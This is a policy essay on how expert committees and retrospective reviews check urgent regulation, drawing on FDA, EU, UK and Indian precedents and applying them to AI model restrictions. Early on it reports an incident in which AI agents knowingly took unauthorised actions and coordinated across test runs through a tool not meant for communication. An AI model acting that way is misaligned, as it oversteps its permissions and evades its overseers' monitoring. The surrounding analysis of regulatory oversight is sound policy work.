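A regulator can bypass a committee that has already discussed the subject. In 2021 the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. The FDA authorised it a few months later without reconvening the committee, according to Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, so the public did not know what members thought of the newer data. There is no sign that any outside committee saw the evidence behind the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, although an official named CAISI as the source of the analysis.

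When time is short, committee members mostly read summaries. FDA committees normally work from briefing papers by the company and the FDA's own reviewers, while the reviewers keep the patient-level data. Members can read these papers in a few days, but they depend on the company and the reviewers to include awkward results. The EU Scientific Panel's special meeting in October 2026 probably influenced the AI Office's questions to developers, but panel members had no automatic right to see the answers.

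Committee members who review a decision or incident afterwards may see more than anyone could at the time. The UN's scientific panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face attack 67 days after the platform disclosed it. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) reported that by then the experts could compare the agents' written reasoning, which identified their actions as unauthorised, with the record of what they then did. However, no regulator had to respond to the brief.

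A protocol agreed in advance lets experts influence a decision made before they can meet. For example, a committee and an agency could agree that the agency will restrict a model if it breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network in three out of ten attempts. When the results arrived, members would only have to check that the evaluators had run the test properly. The rules for the EU's qualified alert similarly set the required vote in advance and give the AI Office two weeks to respond, but they do not specify which test results should trigger an alert.

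A protocol's main weakness is that it covers only dangers someone has foreseen. In the Hugging Face attack, agents in separate test runs coordinated through an internal software tool not meant for communication, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. A protocol written that spring would probably not have covered this.

### How quickly a US committee can meet

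The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) governs most groups of outsiders that give US agencies collective advice. Congress designed it for openness, and its ordinary timetable is slow for an emergency.

A committee needs a charter before it can meet. The charter defines its mission, duties and expected number of meetings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023). An agency that sets up a new committee on its own initiative must normally announce it at least 15 days before filing the charter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, can approve a shorter period.

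The membership must also be fairly balanced in the points of view represented, but the Act gives no formula for this. A committee on dangerous AI models might need people from developers, universities and the organisations that attackers would target, and the agency would have to check all of them for conflicts of interest. Choosing and vetting the members could easily take longer than the formal notices.

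The agency then has to announce each meeting in the Federal Register at least 15 days ahead. There are several exceptions.

- The president can dispense with the 15 days for reasons of national security.
- Any agency can give shorter notice in exceptional circumstances if it publishes its reasons. The Code of Federal Regulations' *41 C.F.R. §§ 102-3.150* gives a national emergency or natural disaster as examples.
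- The FDA Commissioner can shorten the notice in an emergency or for "other reasons requiring an immediate meeting", according to the text of the FDA's rule on CustomsMobile.
- OSHA's committees can meet sooner in an emergency or when 15 days' notice is impractical, under OSHA's *Notice of meetings* (1983).

A new committee would need about a month for notices alone if the agency published them one after the other and used no exceptions. An existing committee could meet within days in an emergency.

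Members may also gather information, analyse it and draft position papers before the meeting without public notice, because the rules treat this as preparatory work. An agency could send them a test report on the first day and hold the public discussion two weeks later. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics see this as a loophole, since members could settle the substance by email. In 2011 a federal advisory body proposed letting committees deliberate on a public web forum over a longer period. This would suit urgent technical questions well, but nobody had adopted the proposal by October 2023.

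Expert committees can review confidential evidence because an agency can close all or part of a meeting to protect trade secrets, commercial information or classified material. The committee must still keep detailed minutes, but its chair has up to 90 days to certify them. A restriction could begin and end within that period, since the one on Claude Fable 5 lasted only 18 days.

An agency can avoid these requirements by asking several experts for their individual opinions, or by using only federal employees such as CAISI's evaluators. It can do either within hours. The public then gets no notice and no minutes, and outside experts have no chance to challenge each other's reasoning. The Act also does not generally require an agency to follow a committee's advice or to explain why it rejected that advice.

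An agency with a suitable standing committee therefore can't easily blame the law if it doesn't consult that committee. The Commerce Department, for example, could have held a closed meeting of its technology advisory committee at short notice before writing to Anthropic, provided it published its reasons for the hurry.

### Evidence that advice changes decisions

The best available figures come from drug regulation. Daval and colleagues collected the minutes of 409 meetings held by the FDA's 18 human drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and compared each majority vote on a regulatory question with what the FDA later did. By 30 November 2022, the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 comparable votes, or 88%.

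The results for new drugs depended on the direction of the vote and on how long the researchers followed each drug.

| Committee vote on a new drug | Approved within one year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The totals for November 2022 are smaller because the researchers left out eight votes that a later committee vote replaced. Among drugs the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

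These figures show a strong association, but they do not prove that the votes caused the decisions. Persuasion could produce a figure of 88%, but so could either of the two other explanations that Daval and colleagues offer. Advisers may have predicted what the FDA was going to do anyway, or the FDA may have organised a committee to favour the result it wanted.

In some individual cases, the committees seem more likely to have influenced the FDA. They voted against six drugs but supported them at a second meeting, and the FDA then approved all six. However, new evidence may have convinced both the FDA and its advisers. In other cases, committees advised the FDA to wait for trial results. The FDA waited for them before approving a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, but it approved selinexor and olaparib before the results were available.

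The FDA usually did not reconvene a committee before approving a drug that the committee had opposed. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a research review, attributes this to a wish to manage reputational risk and avoid outside scrutiny. That is possible, but Daval and colleagues' data show only how rarely the committees reconvened, not why. Many of the approvals came years after the vote, when the FDA may have had better data.

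The FDA also consulted its committees less often. They met 50 times in 2012 and only 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021. The share of approved drugs that the FDA referred to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. Even a high rate of following committee advice would therefore cover only a small share of the drugs approved in 2021.

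The study is a limited guide to urgent decisions about AI. Only one of the meetings concerned an emergency authorisation, for the COVID-19 treatment molnupiravir, and the 88% figure does not include it. The FDA's vaccine committee was not among the 18 committees studied. Nearly all the votes therefore took place under the ordinary procedure, with months to prepare.

Drug companies have to submit trial results before they can sell a new drug, so the drug stays off the market while a committee reviews it. An AI model may already have millions of users, who can keep using it during a review. Drug committees can also rely on well-established trial methods, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about what their tests measure. The finding most likely to apply to AI is that an agency rarely contradicts a committee's public vote soon after asking for it. It is unknown whether this would hold for a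 private briefing.

### Hydroxychloroquine and the first COVID-19 vaccine

Two FDA decisions in 2020 allow a comparison under real emergency conditions, though the quality of the evidence differed as much as the procedure.

On 28 March the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. It relied mainly on laboratory studies and reports about small numbers of patients, and did not convene an advisory committee. It revoked the authorisation on 15 June because it had concluded that the drug was unlikely to work against the virus and that any benefit no longer outweighed the risks, which included serious heart problems. A large British trial had just found no benefit for hospital patients.

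For vaccines, by contrast, the FDA told manufacturers in October how much safety data it expected, including a median of at least two months' follow-up after vaccination, and it planned to consult its vaccine committee in public. This was close to a protocol agreed in advance, since companies and experts knew the main criteria before the trial results arrived.

Pfizer and BioNTech applied on 20 November. The FDA published the briefing papers two days before the committee met on 10 December. Members questioned the company and FDA staff in a public session, then voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 and over. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day.

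The vote did not visibly change the outcome. Some members who voted no had objected to including 16- and 17-year-olds because there was little data on them, but the FDA included them anyway. The committee contributed mainly by letting outsiders see the evidence and hear where experts disagreed. The FDA also gained credibility. Daval and colleagues note that the agency cites supportive votes in its public statements, as it did when authorising COVID-19 vaccines for children.

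The delay caused by the committee is harder to estimate. The FDA took 21 days from application to authorisation, but its staff spent most of that time analysing the data. Britain's regulator authorised the same vaccine nine days earlier, after taking expert advice in private. The public meeting therefore added roughly nine days at most, and probably fewer, because the FDA also reanalysed the company's raw data. Even a short delay mattered when COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day, although the first doses were too scarce to prevent most of those deaths.

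Convening a committee with the full 15 days' notice would have delayed the hydroxychloroquine decision until mid-April at the latest. Its members would have had very little evidence to review. They could have said so publicly or advised the FDA to limit the drug to clinical trials, but they would not have had the trial results that settled the question in June.

### The Emergency Task Force and SAGE

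The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, set up a pandemic task force in March 2020. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2022/123* (2022) made it a permanent body, the Emergency Task Force. It meets during public health emergencies, and between them to prepare. It advises developers on medicines that could help in an emergency, including on clinical trial design, according to the EMA's *Emergency Task Force (ETF)*.

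During an emergency, the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) Emergency Task Force has to advise a developer within 20 days of receiving complete information about a planned trial. The task force saves time because it assesses requests for advice itself, and because the EMA chooses members for their expertise and can change them as needed. *Composition of the Emergency Task Force (ETF) for preparedness* (2025) was in its 21st revision in December 2025. Members can give detailed advice within 20 days because developers seeking their help have a reason to share confidential plans. An AI developer has much less reason to do so if the likely result is a restriction on its product.

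The EU also has a committee of 44 independent experts that advises the Commission on whether to recognise a health emergency and how to respond, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches work of advisory committee on public health emergencies*. A similar committee for AI could examine a regulator's claim of urgency before the regulator used its emergency powers, without having to review the whole measure.

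The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no fixed membership. The government's chief scientific adviser convenes specialists for a particular emergency, chairs the group and passes its scientific advice to ministers, who decide what to do. Participants receive scientific papers, the latest data and modelling, and questions from government.

SAGE first met about COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, eight days before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The UK government did not publish the list of participants until May, so for more than three months outsiders could not fully judge which fields of expertise the group lacked.

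Quick advice also did not guarantee quick action. On 21 September 2020, SAGE advised ministers to consider several measures immediately, including a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. The government adopted only some of them at first, and England's second national lockdown began 45 days later. Ministers had other considerations, such as the economic damage, and did not have to follow the advice or publish a point-by-point answer. The public did not see the minutes until three weeks after the meeting.

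### Short updates to the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a general assessment of AI risks, so it does not advise on particular decisions, but a regulator that has to act quickly can use it as a starting point if it is recent. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and was soon out of date. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of two shorter "Key Updates", that a yearly publication could not keep pace with changes that sometimes take only weeks.

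That update came out on 15 October 2025 and the next on 25 November, according to the *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The October update covered AI systems' capabilities and the resulting risks, while the November one, also part of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered safeguards and how developers and governments were managing risk.

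In the October update, Bengio and colleagues found that new training techniques, not simply larger models, had driven most of the year's progress. This gave regulators a reason to check the European Commission's training-compute threshold without waiting for the next full edition in February 2026, although it did not prove the threshold wrong.

These updates are unlikely to include a recommendation. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described how developers had added safeguards to several new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons, though they could not show that the danger was real either. A regulator reading this would learn how uncertain the experts were, but would still have to decide whether to act.

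The writers also rely largely on published research. They do not appear to have issued another update since the February 2026 edition, even after the Hugging Face attack. The UN panel did write about the attack. When the United Nations presented the panel's preliminary report, it promised regular assessments and thematic briefs as AI develops.

### Few experts and a narrow question

Critics can object that a rapid panel will consist of available people whom officials already know. This matters in a field as small as AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's Scientific Panel. If he and the people he works with have overlooked something, three apparently separate bodies may make the same mistake.

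Officials may also choose advisers who are likely to agree with them. A researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) said the FDA had convened ad hoc committees with "apparent intellectual conflicts of interest" on topics the administration favoured. This was one critic's description, but a regulator assembling a panel in two days has more freedom to choose its members than one using a standing committee.

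A regulator can reduce both problems by recruiting before an emergency. FDA committees typically combine permanent members with temporary voting members who are experts in the subject of a particular meeting, as Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. An AI agency could keep a similar list of specialists in network security, biology and model testing who have already declared their interests and obtained clearances. It could then consult five people at short notice without choosing them only because they were available.

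The way a government frames its question is a harder problem, because adding experts does not solve it. Daval and colleagues found that the wording of FDA voting questions varied substantially and may have influenced the votes. The UK's public inquiry into the pandemic concluded in 2024 that government advisers on emergency preparedness had too little freedom to dissent and that "groupthink" had often undermined their advice.

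Suppose an agency asks its advisers whether a new AI model can help someone attack a hospital. The answer will often be yes, because many tools can. If the agency asks whether the model helps more than the tools attackers already have, the answer may be no. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about essentially this point in June 2026. A panel asked only the first question could have supported the restriction without considering the second.

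The International AI Safety Report faces a similar objection. The UK government commissioned it, its AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat, and governments nominate the members of its Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio and colleagues reply that the independent experts had "full discretion" over the content of the 2026 edition. The government nominees gave only technical feedback on the October 2025 update. Under the procedures on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, the report should also acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and may note dissenting views.

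That is a fairly strong reply for a general report, whose writers can raise a subject that no government asked about. It does not help a committee that has to answer one question from a regulator at short notice. Its members need the right to reword the question or add their own, which would take very little time. Critics of rapid panels should also consider that, without them, officials often choose both the question and the evidence, and no outsider sees either.

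A rapid panel can still do harm if a regulator uses it mainly for approval. The regulator could announce that it had "consulted experts" when the members had only read a two-page briefing an hour before the meeting. If the regulator published the question it asked, a list of the documents members received and the time they had to read them, outsiders could decide how much weight to give the advice. It could publish these details even when the documents themselves had to stay secret.

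## Whether review after the fact holds regulators to account

If outside experts see little of an urgent decision before it is made, most of the checking has to happen later. In retrospective review, experts, the public, a legislature, a court or the regulator itself examine an urgent measure after it has taken effect. Supporters of fast tracks rely on this review when they argue that a regulator can safely act first because someone will correct its mistakes. Urgent rules outside AI give some evidence of how often such mistakes are corrected.

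### Four tests of a review

A review holds a regulator to account if the reviewer is independent of whoever made the decision, sees the evidence behind it, reports by a fixed date, and can force the regulator to change the measure or give a reasoned reply. If one of these conditions is missing, that can cancel the benefit of the others. For example, an independent expert with full access to the evidence achieves little by reporting after the measure has ended.

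| Type of review | Independent? | Sees the evidence? | Fixed deadline? | Can force a change or a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment on a US interim final rule | Commenters are, but the agency judges their comments | Only what the agency publishes | For commenters, but not for the agency | A reply at most, and the agency can avoid it by never issuing a later final rule |
| Committee vote on an urgent EU act | Yes, members represent national governments | What the Commission supplies, plus national expertise | Yes | Yes, by qualified majority under the examination procedure |
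| Vote in the UK Parliament | Partly, because the government usually controls the Commons | What ministers publish or tell members | Yes | Yes, but only by rejecting the whole instrument |
| US courts | Yes | The agency's record | No | Yes, unless the case has become moot |
| Sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it | There is no reviewer | Nobody has to look at it | Yes | The measure ends without a new decision |
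| The regulator's own evaluation | No | Yes, usually all of it | Only if a law sets one | No |

None of the six fully passes all four tests. The EU committee comes closest, but the AI Act does not let the Commission use the urgent procedure that leads to its vote. After the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, four members of Congress asked independent questions and set a deadline, but they could not make the Commerce Department answer.

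### Late comments on US rules

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has twice tallied how agencies handled comments on rules they had already issued. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without proposing them first. These were all such rules from 2007 to 2010 and a sample from 2003 to 2006. GAO then looked for any follow-up by the end of June 2012.

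GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers major interim final rules from 20 January 2013 to 20 January 2025. Two analysts classified each rule separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

| | 2012 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Rules examined | 123 | 116 |
| Agency invited comments | 77 | 115 |
| Agency received comments | At least 63 | 109 |
| Agency issued a follow-up rule | 51 | 52 |
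| Agency changed the text | 31 | Not counted |

In the 2012 study, agencies changed 31 of the 77 rules on which they had invited comments, most often because of the comments. For example, the Department of Homeland Security removed two requirements from a rule on screening air cargo, which made the rule cheaper to follow. That correction took almost two years, from September 2009 to August 2011.

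Agencies did not follow up on another 26 of the 77 rules, although at least 15 of those 26 had received comments. One of these rules defined a "pre-existing condition" for health insurance and drew 4,627 comments. Officials told GAO that about 4,100 of them concerned a single point and that the comments had influenced later guidance. The comments may therefore have had some effect, but commenters had no published reply to learn this from.

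The 2026 study's results were similar. Agencies documented how they had considered comments on 49 rules, or 45% of those that received any. They never issued a later final rule for 64 of the 116 rules. GAO also reported that agencies now invite comments more often, on 99% of rules compared with 63% in the earlier study. Much of that increase may come from how GAO chose the rules, because the earlier study included every kind of major rule issued without a proposal, while the newer figure covers only interim final rules, which normally include a request for comments.

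Some of the 64 rules probably did not need a final version. Thirty of the 116 implemented the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic loan scheme for small businesses that stopped taking applications in 2021. But the pandemic cannot fully explain why agencies leave interim rules unfinalised. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a 2020 count showing that agencies had never finalised about 60% of the interim final rules published since the early 1990s.

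In 2012, GAO recommended that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees rulemaking, encourage agencies to answer late comments. OMB refused. It said that the right response depended on the rule and the agency's resources, and that it knew of no compelling evidence that general guidance would help much. GAO replied that an agency could simply post a summary of its answers online.

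### Votes that rarely go against the government

In the published figures, EU committees almost never vote against the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), its agriculture committees gave 84 positive opinions in 2024 and its climate committees gave 20. Neither group gave a negative opinion, although the agriculture committees twice failed to reach any opinion.

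These figures are of little use for judging urgent acts, because the Commission counts urgent and ordinary acts together. Under the ordinary examination procedure, a negative opinion blocks a draft, so the Commission has good reason to rewrite one that it expects member states to vote down. Member states may therefore have won changes that do not appear in the totals. They have less chance to win changes to an urgent act, which is already in force when they vote.

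In the UK, the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, counted more than 500 pandemic-related statutory instruments by March 2022. Most did not need an approval vote. Others took effect at once and needed an approval vote afterwards, and neither House rejected any of these.

The first lockdown in England shows how late such a vote can come. Ministers made the regulations on 26 March 2020. The Commons approved them 39 days later and the Lords 47 days later, because the Easter break did not count towards the 28-day limit. By then ministers had amended the regulations once, so a vote against the original text would have been a clumsy way to change the rules people were following.

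Members of Parliament had more success changing the procedure. The Coronavirus Act 2020 required the Commons to vote every six months on whether its temporary powers should continue. Before the vote in September 2020, Conservative backbenchers threatened to rebel over the lack of advance votes on lockdown rules. The government promised that, wherever possible, MPs would vote on significant national measures before they took effect. Counting only rejected instruments would miss this concession. On 4 November the Commons approved England's second national lockdown, which began the next day.

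India sets a much shorter deadline for reviewing emergency orders to block websites and social media posts. Under rules made in 2009, a senior official can order a block without first hearing the publisher, but must bring the case before a committee within 48 hours. The committee makes a recommendation, and the official must lift the block if the ministry does not approve it. This review meets the test on deadlines, but it is not independent because the committee's members are all government officials.

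The outcomes are hard to assess because India's government does not appear to publish the number of emergency orders that were reversed. It told Parliament that it had blocked 9,849 web addresses in 2020, but that total includes addresses blocked under ordinary orders, and the rules keep individual orders confidential.

In one case that became public, the ministry ordered Twitter on 31 January 2021 to block 257 web addresses connected with farmers' protests. The committee considered the order the next day, and it remained in force. Twitter restored the accounts anyway, then withheld many of them again after the government threatened legal action. A review can therefore meet its 48-hour deadline without giving outsiders any way to judge whether it was thorough.

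In the United States, major rules must normally wait 60 days before taking effect, which gives Congress time to examine them. Agencies published effective dates inconsistent with that wait for 119 of 462 major rules between January 2021 and January 2025, according to GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026). An agency that claims good cause does not have to wait, so Congress may first examine an urgent rule when companies are already following it.

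### When a court case becomes moot

Courts are the most independent reviewers, but they need a dispute in which a ruling would still make a practical difference to the parties. Otherwise the case is moot, which can happen when the government withdraws the measure, the measure expires, or the agency replaces it with a properly made rule.

On 3 July 2025, for example, EPA claimed good cause and used an interim final rule to postpone several pollution deadlines for steel plants. It moved some deadlines from 2025 or 2026 to 3 April 2027, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Clean Air Council v. EPA* (2026). Environmental groups sued within the month, but EPA took comments and issued a final rule in December.

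The court dismissed the challenge to the interim rule on 17 July 2026, 379 days after EPA had issued it. Hart-Curran and Kranz quote the judges as saying that they "could provide no meaningful relief" even if EPA had lacked good cause. Cancelling the interim rule would have changed nothing, because the final rule now postponed the deadlines. The groups could still challenge the final rule, but no judgment could undo the five months in which plants had benefited from a rule made without prior comment. The same court had dismissed a similar challenge in December 2025, after EPA finalised an interim rule on methane from oil and gas sites.

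The lawsuits may still have had some effect. EPA completed both final rules within about five months, whereas more than half of the interim rules in the newer GAO count never became final. An agency that expects to lose a case over good cause has a strong reason to take comments and issue a final rule before the court decides. The public then gets the consultation it should have had earlier, although by then the agency may be reluctant to change its mind.

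Challengers do better when they reach a judge before the agency has repaired its mistake. In February 2026, the Justice Department issued an interim final rule under which many people facing deportation would have lost their appeals by default. A federal judge cancelled that part of the rule because it had needed public comment first. The government appealed on 8 May, so the first round in court took about three months.

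Very short measures are the hardest to challenge. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, dropped its lawsuit once service returned. US courts can still hear a dispute that has ended if it is "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The measure must be too short-lived for a court to decide the case in time, and the same party must reasonably expect to face it again. Legion could have argued that it met both conditions, because Commerce had reserved the right to restrict the models again. A court might have found the prospect of another order too speculative.

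### Leaving a faulty rule in place

A US court that finds a rule unlawful normally cancels ("vacates") it. Sometimes it instead sends the rule back to the agency to fix and leaves it in force in the meantime, which lawyers call remand without vacatur.

The D.C. Circuit set out the usual test for whether to cancel a flawed rule in *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). Judges consider how serious the error is, including whether the agency could likely justify the same rule on a second attempt, and how much disruption cancelling the rule would cause. The court treats a failure to take comments as a serious error that normally requires it to cancel the rule, as it did in *Mack Trucks*.

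The same court made an exception in *Sugar Cane Growers Cooperative v. Veneman* (2002). The judges held that the Agriculture Department should have taken comments before giving sugar farmers government-owned sugar in return for ploughing up part of their crop. But the farmers had already destroyed the crops and received the sugar. The court saw no way to restore the earlier position, so it left the programme in place.

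An emergency AI rule could raise both considerations. Suppose an agency required developers to block help with attacks on hospitals, and a court later found that it should have consulted the developers first. If the attacks were continuing, cancelling the rule at once might expose patients while the agency spent months on a replacement. Leaving the rule in place would protect patients, but the developers would still have to comply despite winning their case, and the agency would have little reason to hurry. A court can reduce that problem by setting a deadline for the agency to correct its mistake, or by cancelling the rule from a future date.

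### Why reversals are rare

Reversals may be rare because most urgent measures were sound. The 2012 study offers some support for this. In 84 of the 123 rules, the agency described a law that allowed or required it to skip the proposal, dictated the rule's content, or set a deadline too short for consultation. About 70% of the rules involved payments to the public, such as disaster aid. A reviewer will find little to correct in a rule that pays people an amount Congress has already fixed.

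That explanation is less convincing for rules in which the agency had a choice. Agencies changed the text of 31 of the 51 rules on which they invited comments and later followed up, which would be surprising if nearly all the original rules had been right. However, agencies may have followed up mainly on rules they already wanted to change, and some of the changes may have been small. An emergency rule on dangerous AI models would be more like the rules that left agencies a choice, because no law is likely to dictate the test or the threshold.

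The other explanation is that reviewers are weak, late or short of evidence, and each of these has some support. India's committee consists of officials reviewing an official's order. The D.C. Circuit reached the steel case a year after EPA had acted. GAO found that only 18 of 55 interim final rules meant to relieve the effects of the pandemic included information on costs and benefits, compared with 38 of 41 issued before the pandemic. Outsiders would have found it harder to show that a pandemic rule cost too much when the agency had not published an estimate.

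Researchers could separate these explanations by having independent experts examine a random sample of urgent measures, including ones nobody challenged. The experts would judge each measure twice, first on what the regulator knew at the time and then on what was known a year later, without being told whether it had been reversed. The researchers would also need a sample of ordinary measures for comparison, since full consultation does not prevent every mistake.

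If the experts found few faults, the benign explanation would look right. If they found many faults that the original reviewers had left alone, researchers could see where the failures were most common. If quick reviews corrected many more faults than slow ones, the likely cause would be lateness. Lack of evidence would be the likely cause if reviewers with full access did much better than those who had only a summary. If even prompt and well-informed reviewers rarely corrected anything, the most likely cause would be their lack of power or independence.

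Better official records would help too. The European Commission's *Working of committees in 2023* (2024) already gives overall figures for positive, negative and missing opinions. The Commission could also list urgent acts separately and record which drafts it changed before a vote. For AI, the most useful record would be the exact version of the model and the test that led to the decision, so that another evaluator could repeat the test. Without that record, a dispute like the one over Fable 5 may depend on whose description of the test people believe.

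### A six-month review of a seven-week lead

The median leading model on Epoch AI's index held its place for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change three or four times before a six-month review reported, though six months sounds prompt by the standards of ordinary rulemaking. A six-month review of the Anthropic order would have been due on 12 December 2026, 165 days after Commerce lifted the order.

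Reviewers could still help correct the rule. Suppose an agency restricted all models trained with more than a set amount of computation because one of them had helped attackers. Six months later, experts might find that the danger came from the tools connected to that model rather than the size of its training run. The agency could then revise the rule before it restricted more harmless models or missed dangerous ones.

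A late review can also affect the next emergency. If a court or committee finds that the agency overstated a test result, officials will probably check the next one more carefully. A written finding is more useful for this than an unexplained withdrawal. Commerce lifted its order without publishing a technical assessment, so later developers and officials don't know what evidence was enough.

Compensation is possible but often difficult to obtain. The Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies usually challenge US agencies, does not provide for money damages, so a company needs another legal basis. Sorenson had one because it claimed payments from a fund that the FCC ran. In the EU, a company generally has to show that an institution committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect the company, and that the breach caused its loss. An ordinary misjudgement under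 time pressure may not meet that standard.

However, reviewers cannot restore a developer's missed launch date, and customers who moved to a rival during a ban may stay there. If the regulator was wrong not to act and a developer published dangerous model weights in the meantime, nobody can recall them. These losses are a reason to check the most important evidence within days or weeks and leave the wider questions for the six-month review. In the first check, an evaluator could repeat the test and compare the model with others already available. Reviewers would need more time to judge the measure's costs and whether it reduced harm.

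### Proposed safeguards and their costs

Seidenfeld (2024) described the underlying problem with the good cause exception, which is that skipping public comment avoids the harm of delay but makes the rule less likely to serve the public interest. Proposals for review after the fact are meant to restore some of that lost public benefit without slowing the rule down.

The most detailed US proposals come from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. ACUS's *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024) recommends that agencies allow at least 30 days for comments on an interim final rule, and in most cases at least 60. People should be able to comment on the agency's claim of urgency as well as the rule's content. The agency should then answer all significant comments in a new final rule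 that confirms, changes or withdraws the interim one.

ACUS also wants agencies to consult informally before acting when possible, and to prioritize major interim rules for retrospective review. But it sets no deadline for the final rule, asking only that agencies issue it "as expeditiously as possible" given their resources and priorities. It asks them to state an expiry date only if the rule has one. ACUS's recommendations do not bind agencies, and GAO noted in 2012 that agencies had not carried out a similar recommendation it made in 1995.

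Automatic expiry would fill the largest gap in the US procedure, because an agency could no longer keep an interim rule indefinitely by doing nothing. It could also give legislators some leverage, as the six-monthly vote on the Coronavirus Act did. But protection may end while the danger continues, or companies may wait for a rule to expire instead of complying. The expiry date would also need to be realistic, since the Treasury's investment rule took 507 days and a 180-day limit would require a much faster process.

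Regulators can also renew temporary controls as a matter of routine. Controls under the 0Y521 export category, which the law firm Mayer Brown suggested in 2026 for advanced models, normally last one year unless BIS renews them. BIS used the category in January 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images, and extended the control in 2021 and 2022. The extensions may have been justified, but a renewal that needs no new evidence gives little protection. A legislature could require the regulator to publish an updated risk assessment with each renewal.

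A fixed date for expert review would have helped with the Anthropic order, since the evidence for it stayed private after it ended. The review should go ahead even if the regulator withdraws the measure. Otherwise, the regulator could avoid criticism by withdrawing it just before the date. The review would take up the time of a small group of specialists, perhaps during another emergency. Experts who report very early may also have to say that they cannot yet judge, which would still be useful if the regulator had claimed to be certain.

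The main burden of a duty to answer is staff time. One interim rule in the newer GAO study received more than 120,000 comments, and no agency could reply to each person. ACUS avoids this problem by limiting the duty to significant comments, which an agency can group by subject. Lawyers may still turn the answers into defensive documents that reveal little. The same duty would take little staff time for expert advice, because a panel might make only five or six recommendations. Under the EU's rules, for example, the AI Office could explain in a page or two why it closed a qualified alert.

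Published dissents would let outsiders see whether experts had disagreed over advice that appeared unanimous. The FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine despite a publicly divided committee vote. But public disagreement can reduce compliance in an emergency, and companies will quote dissents in court. Members who fear personal attacks may also keep quiet. A panel could publish reasons without names, or delay details that would help attackers, as long as it set a date for releasing them.

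Regulators could avoid some of these problems by drafting measures in advance. An agency could publish a template order for a dangerous AI system, with blanks for the name of the model, the test result and the expiry date. Developers, security researchers and hospitals could comment on it without time pressure. In an emergency, the agency would have to justify only the facts it filled in. This would also meet much of Anthropic's request for a transparent statutory process.

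The draft would need regular revision, however, since a test written in January might miss what models can do by June. Developers might also train their models to pass the published test without making them much safer. And a ready-made order is easier to use, which helps in a real emergency but is a risk if officials want leverage over a particular company.

Safeguards that depend on an agency's goodwill may not last. From 1971, the US health department had a policy of inviting comments even on some rules that the law exempted, and of using the good-cause exception "sparingly". It dropped the policy in March 2025, saying that the extra steps imposed costs and reduced its flexibility, as Hart-Curran and Kranz recount. A legislature that wants reliable review would therefore have to write the duties into the law that grants the emergency power. The most useful combination would probably be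 an expiry date and a rule that the regulator may renew the measure only after answering the expert review. The regulator could still act immediately, but the measure would lapse if the regulator never answered the review.
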